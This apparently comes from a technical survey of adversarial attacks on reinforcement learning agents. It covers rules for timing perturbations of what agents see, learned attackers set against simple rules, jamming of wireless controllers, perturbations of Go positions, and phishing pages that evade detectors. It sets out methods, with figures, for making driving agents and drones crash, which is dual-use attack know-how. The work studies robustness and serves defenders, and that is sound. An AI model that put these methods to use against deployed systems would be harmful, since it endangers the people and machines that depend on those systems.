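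The gap also depends on the scale of a game's scoring, which has nothing to do with how much is at stake. Suppose a DQN victim's Q-values for three actions are 2, 1 and 0, which the conversion turns into a gap of 0.58. If the same game awarded ten times as many points, the gap would be above 0.999, and if it awarded a tenth as many, the gap would be 0.07. An attacker therefore has to choose a new threshold for each game.

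Duplicate actions cause another problem. *Delving into adversarial attacks on deep policies* (Kos and Song, 2017) points out that Pong has six actions but only three different effects. A victim that gives moving up a 90 per cent probability might split it equally between two "up" actions. If the other four actions share the remaining 10 per cent equally, the gap between the most and least likely actions is 0.425, so an attacker with a threshold of 0.5 does not attack.

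### High values and low values

Kos and Song based their timing rule on the *value function*, an estimate of the total reward the victim can still expect. An A3C agent learns this estimate alongside its policy. In Pong, their attacker disturbed an image only when the estimate was above 1.4, which they took to mean that the victim was close to scoring.

The attacker disturbed about 120 images per episode. When Kos and Song instead disturbed every tenth image regardless of the situation, they disturbed about 125 per episode but did much less damage. Because the two attacks disturbed nearly the same number of images, this comparison is better evidence that timing matters than the one with constant attack. However, it covers only one game and one training algorithm.

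They also found a way to save computation without choosing when to attack. The attacker calculated a new disturbance at every tenth image and reused it for the next nine. This worked as well as calculating a new one for every image, though the attacker still had to alter every image.

*Defending Observation Attacks in Deep Reinforcement Learning via Detection and Denoising* (2022) uses the same signal in the opposite way. Its attacker acts only when the value estimate is below a threshold, because a low value may mean that the victim is already in trouble, like a running robot about to fall.

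Each rule makes sense for its own example. A Pong player with a high value is about to win a point, which the attacker can prevent. A running robot collects reward for as long as it stays upright, so a low value can mean that a small push would end the run. But the attacker can't tell from a value estimate alone how much difference a disturbance would make. Suppose a victim expects a reward of 10 in one situation and would still get 9.5 if misled. In another, it expects 3 and would get nothing if misled. An attacker following the high-value rule would choose the first situation and reduce the victim's reward by 0.5, although attacking in the second would reduce it by 3. The low-value rule can fail too, for instance when it leads the attacker to disturb a robot that was going to fall anyway.

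### Looking a few steps ahead

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Stealthy and Efficient Adversarial Attacks against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tried to predict the damage itself. Their attacker first trains a model that predicts the next state from the current state and the victim's action. At each step $t$, it then does the following:

1. It predicts the state $s_{t+M}$ that the victim will reach in $M$ steps without interference.
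2. It lists every sequence of $N$ actions that it could make the victim take, and predicts the state $s'_{t+M}$ that would follow from each.
3. It compares the predictions using a hand-made measure of danger, $T$. If some sequence gives $|T(s'_{t+M}) - T(s_{t+M})| > \Delta$, the attacker disturbs the next $N$ images to bring about that sequence. Otherwise it waits for the next step and starts again.

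In the driving simulator TORCS, $T$ was the car's distance from the centre of the track. The attacker considered disturbing a single step, compared 200 steering angles, and looked three steps ahead. In one run, it found no attack worth making at step 36, but at step 64 it found a steering angle that would put the car in danger by step 67. It was right about which moments were critical 81.5 per cent of the time.

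Sun and colleagues report that the look-ahead rule needed to disturb only one step in TORCS and two in Pong and Breakout. The preference-gap rule needed about 80 steps in TORCS, six in Pong and five in Breakout to do the same damage. In TORCS, the preference-gap rule tended to attack on a straight stretch of road, where the victim had a strong preference because it could earn a lot of reward. The look-ahead rule attacked near a corner, where the car was unstable and a wrong turn of the wheel could cause a crash. A strong preference is therefore not a reliable sign that a mistake would do much damage.

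In the two video games, two disturbed steps make the bat miss the ball only once. A game of Pong runs to 21 points, so an attacker who wants the victim to lose every point would need to disturb at least 42 steps. Sun and colleagues also contrast their result with the 25 per cent of steps that Lin and colleagues reported, but in their own tests the preference-gap rule needed only 9.0 per cent in Pong and 4.5 per cent in Breakout.

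The computation needed to look ahead grows quickly with the number of steps. With Pong's six actions, there are 36 sequences of two steps but about 60 million sequences of ten. Predictions also become less accurate further ahead. In 2017, Lin and colleagues used predicted images to steer victims into a chosen situation. They succeeded more than 70 per cent of the time in three games when the target was less than 40 steps away. They did worse in Seaquest and Chopper Command, where randomly behaving enemies made the predictions less accurate.

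The measure of danger has to suit the task. Sun and colleagues found that the game's own reward became a poor substitute for such a measure as they predicted further ahead. Their formula also counts a change in either direction as damage, even if the disturbance would bring a straying car back to the middle of the road.

### One pixel in six images

Lin, Kos and Song, and Sun all gave the attacker access to the victim's gradients. In *Minimalistic Attacks*, Qu, Sun and colleagues (2019) allowed the attacker only to send images to the victim and read the returned action probabilities. They also let it change only a few pixels in a few images.

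Their timing rule uses the *entropy* of the action probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_m$, which measures how undecided the victim is:

$$\zeta_t = -\frac{1}{\log m} \sum_{i=1}^{m} p_i \log p_i.$$

The result is 0 if the victim is certain of its action and 1 if it gives all actions equal probability. The attacker attacks when $\zeta_t$ is below a threshold. For the two made-up moments in Pong, the entropy is 0.34 when the ball is about to arrive and very close to 1 when it is far away, so this rule selects the same moment as the preference gap.

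To create a disturbance, the attacker starts with ten random candidates, each a set of pixels and new shades for them. It keeps the best, then recombines and slightly alters them to make new ones. The search stops when the victim's choice changes or after 400 queries. The search was much faster when it started from the disturbance that worked on the previous attacked image, and sometimes that disturbance worked again without any search.

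Qu and colleagues tested this on six Atari games and four training algorithms. In Breakout, changing one of the 7,056 pixels in each selected image cut every agent's score by more than half. In the most extreme case, a DQN agent's score fell from 224 to 13.7 when the attacker altered an average of only six out of about 535 images. At 400 queries per attacked image, plus one query per image to check the timing, this attack takes at most about 3,000 queries per game.

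Breakout is easy to attack in this way. The player has five lives and loses one with each missed ball, so a few well-timed mistakes can end the game. An agent trained with the PPO algorithm also lost much of its score, but this took 27 altered images at the same threshold. The effect of a given threshold depends on the agent under attack. In Pong and Seaquest, the DQN agents were barely affected until the threshold was close to 1, which Qu and colleagues attribute to the way Q-values are converted into probabilities.

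### Large differences or small ones

Li and colleagues note that some published rules are "quite opposite". The preference-gap rule attacks when the victim sees a large difference between its actions. Other rules attack when the Q-values have a low variance, meaning that the actions look almost equally good, in order to keep the attack unnoticed. (The formula for the variance in their paper omits the square, so it always gives zero.)

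*Characterizing Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) makes a stronger claim for low variance, namely that attacks in such states are more effective. But the paper's own derivation supports the opposite. If the attacker changes the victim's action from $a_m$ to $\hat{a}_m$ at step $m$ and then leaves it alone, the victim's expected return falls by

$$\gamma^m \left[ Q(s_m, a_m) - Q(s_m, \hat{a}_m) \right].$$

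According to the derivation, the victim loses more if the attacker chooses an early state whose Q-values have high variance than a later state whose Q-values have lower variance. For example, with $\gamma = 0.99$, a mistake that loses 4 at step 10 lowers the return by 3.6, while a mistake that loses 1 at step 50 lowers it by 0.6.

If the Q-values are accurate, this formula gives the right quantity to compare for a single intervention. It uses the raw difference between Q-values, which avoids the distortion of converting them into probabilities. The attacker still has to decide whether to act now or wait for a better opportunity, and that depends on how many steps and interventions are left. A small gain is worth taking with five interventions left and ten steps to go, but usually not with one intervention left and a hundred steps to go. The rules so far can't account for this because they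 all use a fixed threshold.

The low-variance rule makes some sense if the attacker wants to avoid notice. When a victim is almost indifferent between two actions, a very small disturbance may swap them, and either action looks normal to an observer. But the swap also does little harm. For example, a disturbance that works 90 per cent of the time and lowers the victim's return by 0.1 has an expected effect of 0.09, compared with 1.2 for one that works 30 per cent of the time and lowers it by 4. The score that Li and colleagues use can hide this difference, because half of it is given for changing the victim's action, whether or not the change does harm.

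### What the attacker has to read

These timing rules need different kinds of access, and an attacker who sees only the victim's inputs and chosen actions can't apply most of them directly.

| Rule: attack when… | What the attacker reads | Substitute without that access |
|---|---|---|
| the preference gap is large | Action probabilities or Q-values | A stand-in policy |
| the value estimate is high, or low | The victim's value function | A value function that the attacker trains |
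| predicted danger changes sharply | The victim's policy and a model of the environment | A stand-in policy, with the same model |
| entropy is low | Action probabilities, from one query per image | A stand-in policy |
| a fixed number of steps has passed | Nothing | None needed |

Even the attack by Qu and colleagues needs the agent's action probabilities, which many real agents would not reveal. Someone watching an agent play a game can see which button it presses, but not the probability it gave to the other buttons.

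A stand-in model, like the one Zhao and colleagues trained from recordings, can fill this gap only partly. A model trained to predict moves learns how predictable the victim is, which may be a poor guide to how much harm a mistake would do. If a driving agent always holds the wheel straight on an empty road, the stand-in will predict this with near certainty. The preference-gap rule would then attack on the straight, as it did in TORCS.

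An attacker who uses a stand-in value function must also see rewards. *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* assumes that an attacker can record the victim's states, actions and rewards during an attack, and describes this assumption as easily satisfied in the real world. That is doubtful for rewards, because a deployed agent no longer needs them.

### A few false readings on a simulated road

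By 2025, researchers were training attackers to choose when to attack. Fan, Lei and Chang (2025), in *Sharpening the Spear*, attacked driving agents in SUMO, a traffic simulator. The two tasks were turning left at a junction without traffic lights and merging onto a main road from a slip road. The victim controlled its acceleration, and the attacker could falsify what the victim perceived at no more than four steps per episode.

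Without an attack, the victims crashed in at most 2 per cent of episodes. Under attack, they crashed in 56 to 83 per cent, depending on the task and on how the victim had been trained. The attacker used about three of its four interventions. An episode lasted at most 30 steps, so three interventions took up at least a tenth of it, a higher rate than the preference-gap rule needed in Pong.

The attacker had full access to the victim's policy. It also saw the action the victim was about to take and how many interventions the attacker had left, so it could be more selective when few were left. Fan and colleagues compared it only with other learned attackers, so their results don't show whether a simple rule, such as waiting until the car enters the junction, would have caused as many crashes.

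They also tested an attacker that imitated earlier successful attacks. When they allowed it seven interventions instead of four, its crash rate rose from 51 to 67 per cent at the junction and from 16 to 53 per cent on the slip road. But doubling the maximum size of each disturbance lowered the crash rate on the slip road from 16 to 8 per cent when the attacker had four interventions. An optimal attacker can't do worse with a higher limit, since it could still use the smaller disturbances, so this imitator was far from optimal.

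### Periodic attacks on agents with a world model

Some newer agents learn a *world model*, which predicts how their surroundings will change, and practise on its predictions. *ARB4WM* (Zhang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) benchmarks attacks on four such agents from the Dreamer family. These agents combine each new image with an internal state that carries information from earlier steps, so a false image can continue to affect them in later steps.

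The attacker in the benchmark has full access to the victim but follows a fixed schedule. It disturbs every image, only those in the first or second half of the episode, or every second, fourth or sixth image. Zhang and colleagues compared these schedules on four simulated control tasks. They averaged the victim's performance over disturbances of different sizes, including none, and scaled the result so that perfect performance throughout would score 1. The table gives the results, averaged over five kinds of disturbance, for R2-Dreamer, the most robust of the four agents across the whole benchmark.

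| Images disturbed | Share of images | R2-Dreamer's score |
|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 0.52 |
| First half | 50% | 0.71 |
| Every second | 50% | 0.74 |
| Second half | 50% | 0.78 |
| Every fourth | 25% | 0.93 |
| Every sixth | About 17% | 0.95 |

Three of these schedules disturb half the images, and their scores differ by at most 0.07. Disturbing every fourth image instead of every second raises the score by 0.19, to nearly the level R2-Dreamer reached under random noise. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the internal state can recover if true images arrive often enough.

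They also attribute the greater harm from early attacks to this internal state, which can carry errors forward after the attack has stopped. But an early mistake can be worse even for an agent without memory, since a robot that falls in the first half of an episode may spend the rest of it on the ground. Running the same schedules against agents without memory would help separate the two explanations, but the benchmark includes only Dreamer agents.

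These results seem to conflict with those of Qu and colleagues, who ruined a game of Breakout by altering about 1 per cent of the images. The tasks differ, since an agent that misses the ball in Breakout loses a life, while a robot arm that moves the wrong way can often correct itself at the next step. The timing also differs, because the periodic attacker follows a fixed schedule regardless of how much each moment matters. Kos and Song's attacker did the same when it disturbed every tenth image, and it had little effect.

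Zhang and colleagues didn't test a rule that times attacks according to the situation, so a sparse attack with better timing might still do serious damage to these agents. A look-ahead rule would be a natural one to try. Sun and colleagues had to train a separate prediction model on about 20 million frames, but an attacker with full access to a Dreamer agent could use the agent's own world model.

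## Experiments that set simple rules against stronger attackers

A simple rule can make a victim fail often and still do much less damage than is possible. To measure this gap, researchers compare simple rules with stronger attackers, such as learned attackers and near-exhaustive searches. The gap varies widely. In one video game, the best simple rule did over 99 per cent of the damage that a learned attacker did. In a simulated landing task, a rule did no damage, while a learned attacker lowered the victim's return by 18 per cent.

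### Why a greedy rule can miss the best attack

Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2021), in *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?*, sort the common heuristic attacks on a victim's observations into four classes. (This is a different group from the one behind the look-ahead rule.) At each step, the attacker picks the false observation that does one of the following:

- makes the victim's best action as unlikely as possible
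- makes its worst action as likely as possible
- gives its choice the lowest expected Q-value
- changes its action probabilities as much as possible

All four are greedy, meaning that each choice is based only on the current step. The paper uses very small MDPs to prove that each of them can miss the best attack. In the MDP for the first class, shown here with made-up numbers, the victim can take an exit worth 6 or enter a corridor, where it then chooses between a door worth 10 and a door worth 0. It enters the corridor with probability 0.7 and then picks the door worth 10 with probability 0.8, so the corridor is worth 8. The attacker can shift the first probability by up to 0.2 and the second by up to 0.4.

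| Attack | Chance of entering the corridor | Chance of the good door | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.7 | 0.8 | 7.4 |
| Make the best action less likely at both steps | 0.5 | 0.4 | 5.0 |
| Best attack | 0.9 | 0.4 | 4.2 |

Without later interference, entering the corridor is the victim's best action. But this attacker will interfere at the doors, which cuts the corridor's value from 8 to 4, below that of the exit. The attacker should therefore push the victim into the corridor, but the rule sends it to the exit. The rule fails in this way whenever the exit's value lies between the corridor's values with and without interference.

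The rule can even do less damage when the attacker becomes more powerful. If the attacker could set both probabilities freely, the rule would send the victim to the exit every time, giving it a reward of 6, while the best attack would reduce that reward to 0.

Timing rules can fail for the same reason. *Learning key steps to attack deep reinforcement learning agents* (Yu, Chen and Lin, 2023) gives a three-step example in which the victim goes left or right at each step and collects a reward at the end. The attacker may interfere twice. The two branches look equally good to the victim at the first step, so an attacker following the preference-gap rule doesn't interfere there, and neither does one following the rule that waits for a high value. Both interfere at the second and third steps, and the victim ends up with −1. An attacker who interferes at the first and third steps can send the victim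 down the other branch, to a reward of −10.

The victim's Q-values are accurate in this example, but only for a future without further attacks. Such examples prove that the rules can fail, but they don't show how often they fail in realistic tasks or how much it matters.

### What learned attackers gained

An attacker can avoid this mistake by solving its own MDP, but if the victim's observations are images, it must then choose among a huge number of false images at every step. Sun and colleagues split this choice between two components. A *director*, trained by reinforcement learning, takes the true state as input and chooses a direction in which to push the victim's action probabilities. An *actor*, which needs no training, uses the victim's gradients to search for the permitted false image that pushes them furthest in that direction. If the victim always takes its top-rated action, the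 director only has to choose a target action, and an Atari game has at most 18 actions.

Sun and colleagues proved that an optimal director with an exact actor gives an optimal attack. The attacker needs full access to the victim's network and must observe its rewards, but it doesn't need a model of the game. Training the attacker against DQN victims took 5 million frames, nearly as many as the 6 million needed to train the victims.

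The table compares this attacker with the best of four simple rules in each game. The last column gives that rule's damage as a share of the learned attacker's.

| Game (DQN victims) | Score without attack | Best simple rule | Director and actor | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxing | 96 | 52 | 19 | 57% |
| Alien | 1,623 | 775 | 256 | 62% |
| Pong | 21 | −14 | −21 | 83% |
| Road Runner | 46,278 | 5,765 | 0 | 88% |
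| Freeway | 34 | 12 | 9 | 88% |
| Tutankham | 227 | 26 | 0 | 89% |
| Seaquest | 10,650 | 2,337 | 2,304 | over 99% |

The learned attacker also did the most damage in six further tests against victims trained with the A2C algorithm. Across all thirteen tests, the median share was 88 per cent. These shares overstate how well the rules perform, because an attacker would have to know in advance which rule to use. One rule, an improved version of the rule that makes the best action less likely, was the best or joint best in eleven of the thirteen tests.

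The disturbances were also very small. In Pong with the DQN victim, no pixel changed by more than 0.0002 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about a twentieth of one step on a scale of 256 shades of grey. An ordinary image file can't store such a small change, so an attacker would have to alter the numbers that enter the network.

Simple rules fell further behind the strongest learned attacker when the victims had been hardened against attack. On four simulated running robots with ordinary training, the best rule did between 66 and 86 per cent of that attacker's damage. Sun and colleagues also tested robots trained alongside an older learned attacker called SA-RL, and against these the best rule did only 23 to 51 per cent. For example, a hardened four-legged robot scored 5,359 without an attack, 4,136 under the best rule and 220 under the director and actor, so a developer who had tested it only with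 simple rules would have thought it fairly safe.

Russo and Proutiere compared their learned attacker with a rule that pushes the victim towards the action with the lowest Q-value. The rule uses the victim's network, which the learned attacker has no access to. At the same disturbance limit, the learned attacker lowered the victim's return by 49.9 per cent in a task where a car has to climb out of a valley, and the rule lowered it by 14.5 per cent. When the task was balancing a pole on a cart, the learned attacker lowered the return by 16.5 per cent and the rule by 6.3 per cent. In a landing task with continuous actions, the victim did very slightly better under the rule than without any attack.

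Another experiment used a six-by-six grid with exits in two opposite corners. The paper's own attack trapped the victim forever from 27 of the 34 other squares. The rule that targets the lowest Q-value trapped it from 26, but the rule that makes the best action less likely trapped it from only 10. Here, picking the better simple rule mattered far more than going from that rule to the strongest attack.

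### Learning only when to attack

Yu and colleagues used reinforcement learning only to time the attacks, and a standard gradient method to generate the disturbances. At each step, their attacker chooses whether to interfere. Its reward is the negative of the victim's reward, minus a fixed penalty for each intervention. A higher penalty leads to fewer interventions, but the attacker has to find by trial and error which penalty corresponds to a given attack budget.

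They compared the result with three other timing methods at the same tampering rate:

| Game | Images disturbed | No attack | Random timing | High value | Preference gap | Learned timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 3.9% | 18 | 15 | 16 | −11 | −21 |
| Space Invaders | 10.3% | 1,063 | 1,292 | 1,018 | 398 | 104 |
| Seaquest | 13.5% | 1,280 | 978 | 662 | 746 | 362 |
| Riverraid | 17.9% | 11,057 | 8,981 | 7,014 | 3,495 | 446 |

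The preference-gap rule clearly beat random timing here and did 58 to 76 per cent as much damage as the learned attacker. The high-value rule did no better than random timing in Pong, although Kos and Song had found it effective in that game against a different kind of victim. Each score is an average over only ten episodes, so small differences mean little.

Training the attacker took 200 million frames, as many as training the victim. After 10 million frames, the attacker clearly beat the simple rules in some games and roughly matched them in others. At that stage, the rules did better in Riverraid when the attack disturbed fewer than a fifth of the images.

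The advantage also depended on knowing the victim's network. When the attacker had to compute its disturbances on a substitute agent, learned timing helped only in Pong. In the other games, no timing method beat random timing, because the disturbances often failed to change the victim's action. This comparison used only the shorter training, so longer training might have helped.

### Learned attackers are not proved optimal

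A learned attacker can fall far short of the best attack. In Pong, SA-RL, which chooses the false observation directly, left the DQN victim with a score of 20 out of 21 after training for as many frames as the director and actor. A simple rule had lowered the victim's score to −14.

The strength of a trained attacker also depends on its training settings. On one of the running robots, Sun and colleagues tried 216 settings for SA-RL, and only one brought the victim's score below 2,000. About a fifth of the settings for their own method did so. For their main results on the robots, they trained 50 attackers and reported the strongest, so a tester who trains only one will probably get a weaker attack.

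The director and actor can also do worse than SA-RL. On another robot, with the same limit on disturbances, SA-RL lowered the score to −660, while the director and actor lowered it only to −356.

Russo and Proutiere improved on the attack they had called "optimal" by using a simple gradient-based rule to guide some of the attacker's experiments during training. In the valley task, the victim averaged −103 without interference, −135 under the rule alone, −163 under the original learned attacker and −174 under the attacker trained with the rule's guidance.

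The director and actor reached the lowest possible score in Pong, Road Runner and Tutankham, so no attack on those victims could have done more damage. The best simple rule did 83 to 89 per cent of that damage in the three games. In most tasks, however, nobody knows the maximum possible damage.

### Jamming a controller

A controller that sends commands over a wireless link can lose control of a machine if an attacker jams the link for long enough. In *Inverting Self-Triggered Control*, Haroon, Rodríguez-Seda and colleagues (2026) studied how little jamming this takes. While the link is jammed, the machine's motors keep following the last command that got through.

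They simulated an upright pendulum, a pole on a cart and a quadrotor drone that moves in a vertical plane. Each had four controllers. One was a linear-quadratic regulator (LQR), a standard controller that sends a new command at every clock tick. The other three were trained by reinforcement learning to send commands less often. A tick lasted 0.05 seconds for the pendulum and 0.04 seconds for the cart and the drone.

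The study compared three attackers:

- **The periodic attacker** jams for four ticks at every other decision, whatever the machine is doing. It needs no information about the machine.
- **The greedy attacker** sees the machine's true state and has a model of its physics. It predicts whether holding the last command for one more tick would take the machine further from balance. If so, it jams for eight ticks, the longest time allowed.
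- **The learned attacker** sees the same state but has no model. It chooses how long to jam, from zero to eight ticks, and learns by attacking the same controller over and over. Haroon and colleagues allowed up to 25,000 training episodes, though it usually reached its best performance within the first tenth of them.

The table gives the average seconds of jamming in episodes that ended in a crash. Where an attack is reported to have failed in some episodes, brackets give the share that ended in a crash.

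| Machine and controller | Periodic | Greedy | Learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, LQR | 1.40 (3%) | 1.08 (87%) | 1.14 |
| Pendulum, three trained controllers | 1.55–2.57 | 1.04–1.08 | 1.06–1.13 |
| Cart and pole, LQR | no crashes | 0.89 (95%) | 0.88 |
| Cart and pole, three trained controllers | 0.34–0.61 | 0.86–0.91 | 0.32–0.55 |
| Quadrotor, LQR | 1.99 | 2.07 (58%) | 0.76 |
| Quadrotor, two trained controllers with frequent commands | 0.60–0.64 | 1.56–1.85 | 1.07–1.24 |
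| Quadrotor, trained controller with the rarest commands | 0.92 | 1.83 | 0.65 |

On the pendulum, the greedy rule used about as much jamming as the learned attacker, although it failed in 13 per cent of episodes against the LQR controller. Once the pendulum starts to tip, the attack that needs the least jamming is to keep jamming until it falls, and the greedy rule does this. Periodic jamming failed in 97 per cent of episodes against the same controller, because the commands that got through between bursts were enough to rebalance the pendulum.

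On the quadrotor with the LQR controller, the greedy rule failed in 42 per cent of episodes, and when it succeeded it needed about 2.7 times as much jamming as the learned attacker. The quadrotor crashes if it tilts too far, drifts too far sideways or leaves its permitted range of heights. The learned attacker usually waited a tick before jamming and often split its jamming into separate bursts, while the greedy rule jammed almost continuously from the start.

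The learned attacker crashed every controller in every episode, but it did not always use the least jamming. Against two of the quadrotor's trained controllers, it needed roughly twice as much as the periodic attacker, whose bursts happened to match the rhythm of the controllers' commands. Haroon and colleagues attribute this partly to their choice of reward, which the attacker receives for any move away from balance and which therefore encourages jamming even when it achieves little. An attacker could be optimal for such a reward and still waste jamming.

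They also retrained the attacker for one quadrotor controller with noisy sensors, and then with no information about the drone's speed. It still caused a crash every time. With moderate noise it used 0.47 seconds of jamming, compared with 0.65 seconds with perfect readings. An optimal attacker could not benefit from noise, since it could add the noise itself. But the difference in jamming time may be due to chance, because there were only three training runs per setting.

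### A lower bound on the jamming needed

Under certain assumptions, Haroon and colleagues also calculated a number of jammed ticks below which no attack can succeed. They measure the machine's distance from balance by $V = x^{\top} P x$, where $x$ lists the machine's deviations in position and speed and the matrix $P$ weights them. $V$ is 0 at perfect balance. It starts at $V_0$, and the machine can crash only if $V$ reaches $V_{\text{crit}}$.

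During a jammed tick, the machine moves without fresh commands. Let $G_1$ be the largest factor by which one such tick can multiply $\sqrt{V}$, from any starting point. One jammed tick then multiplies $V$ by at most $G_1^2$, and $N$ of them by at most $G_1^{2N}$. The proof assumes that whenever a command gets through, the controller reduces $V$. Unjammed time therefore can't help the attacker, and for every schedule with $N$ jammed ticks,

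$$V_{\text{end}} \le V_0\, G_1^{2N}.$$

A crash requires the right-hand side to reach $V_{\text{crit}}$. Taking logarithms gives

$$N \ge \frac{\log(V_{\text{crit}}/V_0)}{2 \log G_1}.$$

For the pendulum, $G_1 = 1.22$ and $\log(V_{\text{crit}}/V_0) = 3.29$, so $V$ has to grow about 27-fold. The formula gives $3.29 / (2 \times 0.199) \approx 8.3$, so the attacker needs to jam at least nine ticks. In the simulation, an attacker who jammed continuously from the start needed 30 ticks to crash the pendulum in at least 95 per cent of episodes.

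The bound of nine assumes that the pendulum always moves in the direction in which $V$ grows fastest, and it uses the average starting value of $V$, whereas the 30 ticks had to be enough for nearly every start. The proof also replaces the pendulum's true physics with a linear approximation and assumes that the held command is the one for perfect balance. The bound is therefore a useful guide for the simulated pendulum, but it isn't guaranteed to hold.

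Such a bound limits how good the unknown optimal attack can be. If a rule needed ten ticks and the bound were nine, we would know without training any attacker that the rule was nearly optimal. If the rule needs far more ticks than the bound, either the rule is poor or the bound is loose, and testing a stronger attacker can help us decide which.

For the quadrotor, the bound is five ticks, but 80 ticks of unbroken jamming caused a crash in only 91 per cent of episodes. The learned attacker needed 31 ticks to cause a crash in 95 per cent, so much of the gap was due to the weakness of unbroken jamming. For the pendulum, the learned attacker needed 34 ticks, slightly more than unbroken jamming. This suggests that unbroken jamming is a good rule for the pendulum and that the bound is loose, but a better attack could still exist.

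The quadrotor also shows that the attack schedule with the highest upper bound on $V$ doesn't necessarily do the most damage. For a fixed number of jammed ticks, the bound is highest when they form a single block, because every command that gets through lowers the bound. Earlier researchers had proved that a single block is optimal for some simpler systems, but the learned attacker did better on the quadrotor with separate bursts.

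### Checking nearly every edit in Go

A search can sometimes cover nearly all possible attacks. In *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?*, Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) tested Go programs that combine a neural network with a tree search, which explores possible continuations before choosing a move. They took positions from recorded games and added one or two stones that made no real difference to either side's chances. The attack succeeded if the program then made a bad mistake.

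Each game had about 600,000 possible edited positions on average. Lan and colleagues used a strong program, KataGo with 800 search simulations per position, to check that an edit was harmless and that the resulting move was bad. Checking every edited position this way would have taken too long.

They saved most of this work with an inequality. Suppose the attack is meant to make the victim misjudge its chance of winning by at least 0.7, and an edit counts as harmless if it changes the examiner's estimate by at most 0.1. The victim's estimate for the edited position must then differ from the examiner's estimate for the original position by at least 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6. The examiner doesn't have to do any new work to check this. The test eliminated over 99 per cent of the candidates and can't eliminate a successful one.

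The program also takes a less certain shortcut as it searches backwards through the game. It assumes that if a stone would matter at some point, that stone would also have mattered earlier. This is usually true, but the search may miss some attacks when it isn't. Together, the shortcuts usually made the search more than 100 times faster than checking everything.

The attacker needs the victim's win estimates or move choices and a strong examiner, but not gradients or training. Against four programs that played without tree search, it found an edit that led to a disastrous move in 82 to 93 per cent of games. A move counted as disastrous if it lowered the chance of winning by at least 70 percentage points. Tree search gave some protection. Against KataGo with 50 simulations per move, the attack succeeded in 68 per cent of 19 games, with the threshold lowered to 50 percentage points. The attack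 used about 90,000 evaluations by the victim and 42,000 by the examiner per game.

The search covers almost every edit, so in the remaining 32 per cent of games there is probably no edit of this kind that works. Lan and colleagues didn't test a simple rule for placing stones, but their results show how much one restriction would weaken the attack. An attacker limited to a single stone succeeded in only 21 per cent of the same games, so it would miss more than two-thirds of the vulnerable ones.

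The search covers only a narrow kind of attack. A real opponent can't add stones to the board at will, and Lan and colleagues had no way to steer a program into the positions they found. Amateur players agreed that 90 per cent of a sample of edits were harmless. They recognised every mistake by programs without tree search, but only 70 per cent of the mistakes by programs with it.

### A learned schedule against a good fixed rule

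A learned attacker's advantage can shrink when it is compared with a well-chosen rule. *RLGPA* (Zhou, He and colleagues, 2026) attacks image classifiers, which are not agents, but the attack is itself a series of decisions. The attacker sees only the label the classifier assigns. It starts with a heavily altered image that already gets the wrong label, and restores groups of pixel values to their originals as long as the label stays wrong. The aim is to leave as few values altered as possible.

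A scheduler trained by reinforcement learning sets the size of the groups and the order in which to try them. Its choices depend on how many altered values remain, how many queries are left and which recent attempts succeeded. The experiment compared it with simpler schedules on 100 small images, with 2,000 queries each. An attack counted as successful if it produced a chosen wrong label with at most 1 per cent of the values altered (about 30 of 3,072).

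| Schedule | Success rate | Median number of altered values |
|---|---|---|
| Learned | 59% | 24.5 |
| One fixed rule: first try values that were easy to restore before | 57% | 25.5 |
| Predetermined sequence | 50% | 30.5 |
| Learned, but unable to read the attack's state | 44% | 44.5 |
| Untrained network | 21% | 122.5 |

The learned schedule does use the attack's state, since it did much worse when the state was hidden. It also beat a random schedule. But its advantage over the fixed rule and the predetermined sequence was small enough to be due to chance, and those two methods left slightly fewer altered values on average. The fixed rule already adapts to earlier attempts on the same image, which may explain why a trained scheduler improves on it so little.

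Training the scheduler took fairly few queries: up to 2,000 on each of 40 images, or at most 80,000 in total. In a separate test on 20 other images, this training reduced the median number of altered values from 165 to 23. Zhou and colleagues call their method a heuristic and don't claim that it finds the smallest possible change, which is NP-hard to find. On larger photographs, a white-box attack altered about a quarter as many values as their method did.

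## Attacks on deployed systems

In the experiments described so far, researchers decided how much time, access and computing power the attacker had. People who attack deployed systems must supply these themselves, and can stop as soon as an attack works well enough. They rarely publish their methods, so the evidence comes from defenders' records, public competitions and researchers who attack deployed products.

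### What phishing and spam attackers do

Some of the best records of attacks concern detectors of spam and phishing pages, which imitate a trusted company's website to steal passwords. These detectors are classifiers rather than agents, but criminals always have a reason to evade them. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) looked for attackers who use the optimised methods found in research papers, and found none in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures.

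They then obtained data from a security company's deep-learning phishing detector. In July 2022 alone, the detector gave uncertain results for about 9,000 phishing pages, which went to human experts. Most of these pages were unlike anything in its training data. In a small sample of the rest, Apruzzese and colleagues found tricks that attackers have used for decades.

An attacker may also be unable to run the search that an optimised attack needs. Facebook's spam detector has four layers, and the first ones are meant to block large-scale attacks, including those that send many trial queries. The system doesn't respond at once, and a spammer may not know that it uses machine learning. Research papers claim success rates above 95 per cent with fewer than 1,000 queries for attacks on image classifiers, but *Do Not Overestimate Black-Box Attacks* found such attacks less effective against real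 cloud services.

Attacks take time as well as queries. In a 2021 contest, teams had to get phishing pages past black-box detectors with as few queries as possible. The winning team needed 320 queries but was the last of the top four to submit, while the third-placed team used 608 and submitted first. Both teams relied on their knowledge of phishing instead of an optimisation method. An attacker with little time might well prefer the third-placed team's approach.

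This evidence supports the claim that simple tactics are common and often work. It is much weaker evidence that nobody uses optimised attacks. The 9,000 pages were the ones the detector was uncertain about, so a page that an optimised attack had made look harmless would never have reached the experts. Incident databases have a similar gap, because they contain only what someone noticed and reported. They also omit most failed attempts, so nobody can calculate a success rate from them. Apruzzese and colleagues concede that real attackers may compute gradients, though nobody can prove it yet.

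Later evidence mostly agrees with theirs. Ji, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Effectiveness and Robustness of Visual Similarity-based Phishing Detection Models*, tested detectors on 451,514 real phishing pages. Six detectors missed an average of 38.6 per cent of the pages that imitated brands the detectors had learned. The researchers examined 6,000 failures by hand. Some pages had a recoloured logo or none, which defeats a detector that identifies the brand by its logo. Others seemed to exploit how a particular kind of detector works, for instance by omitting the login form it looks for.

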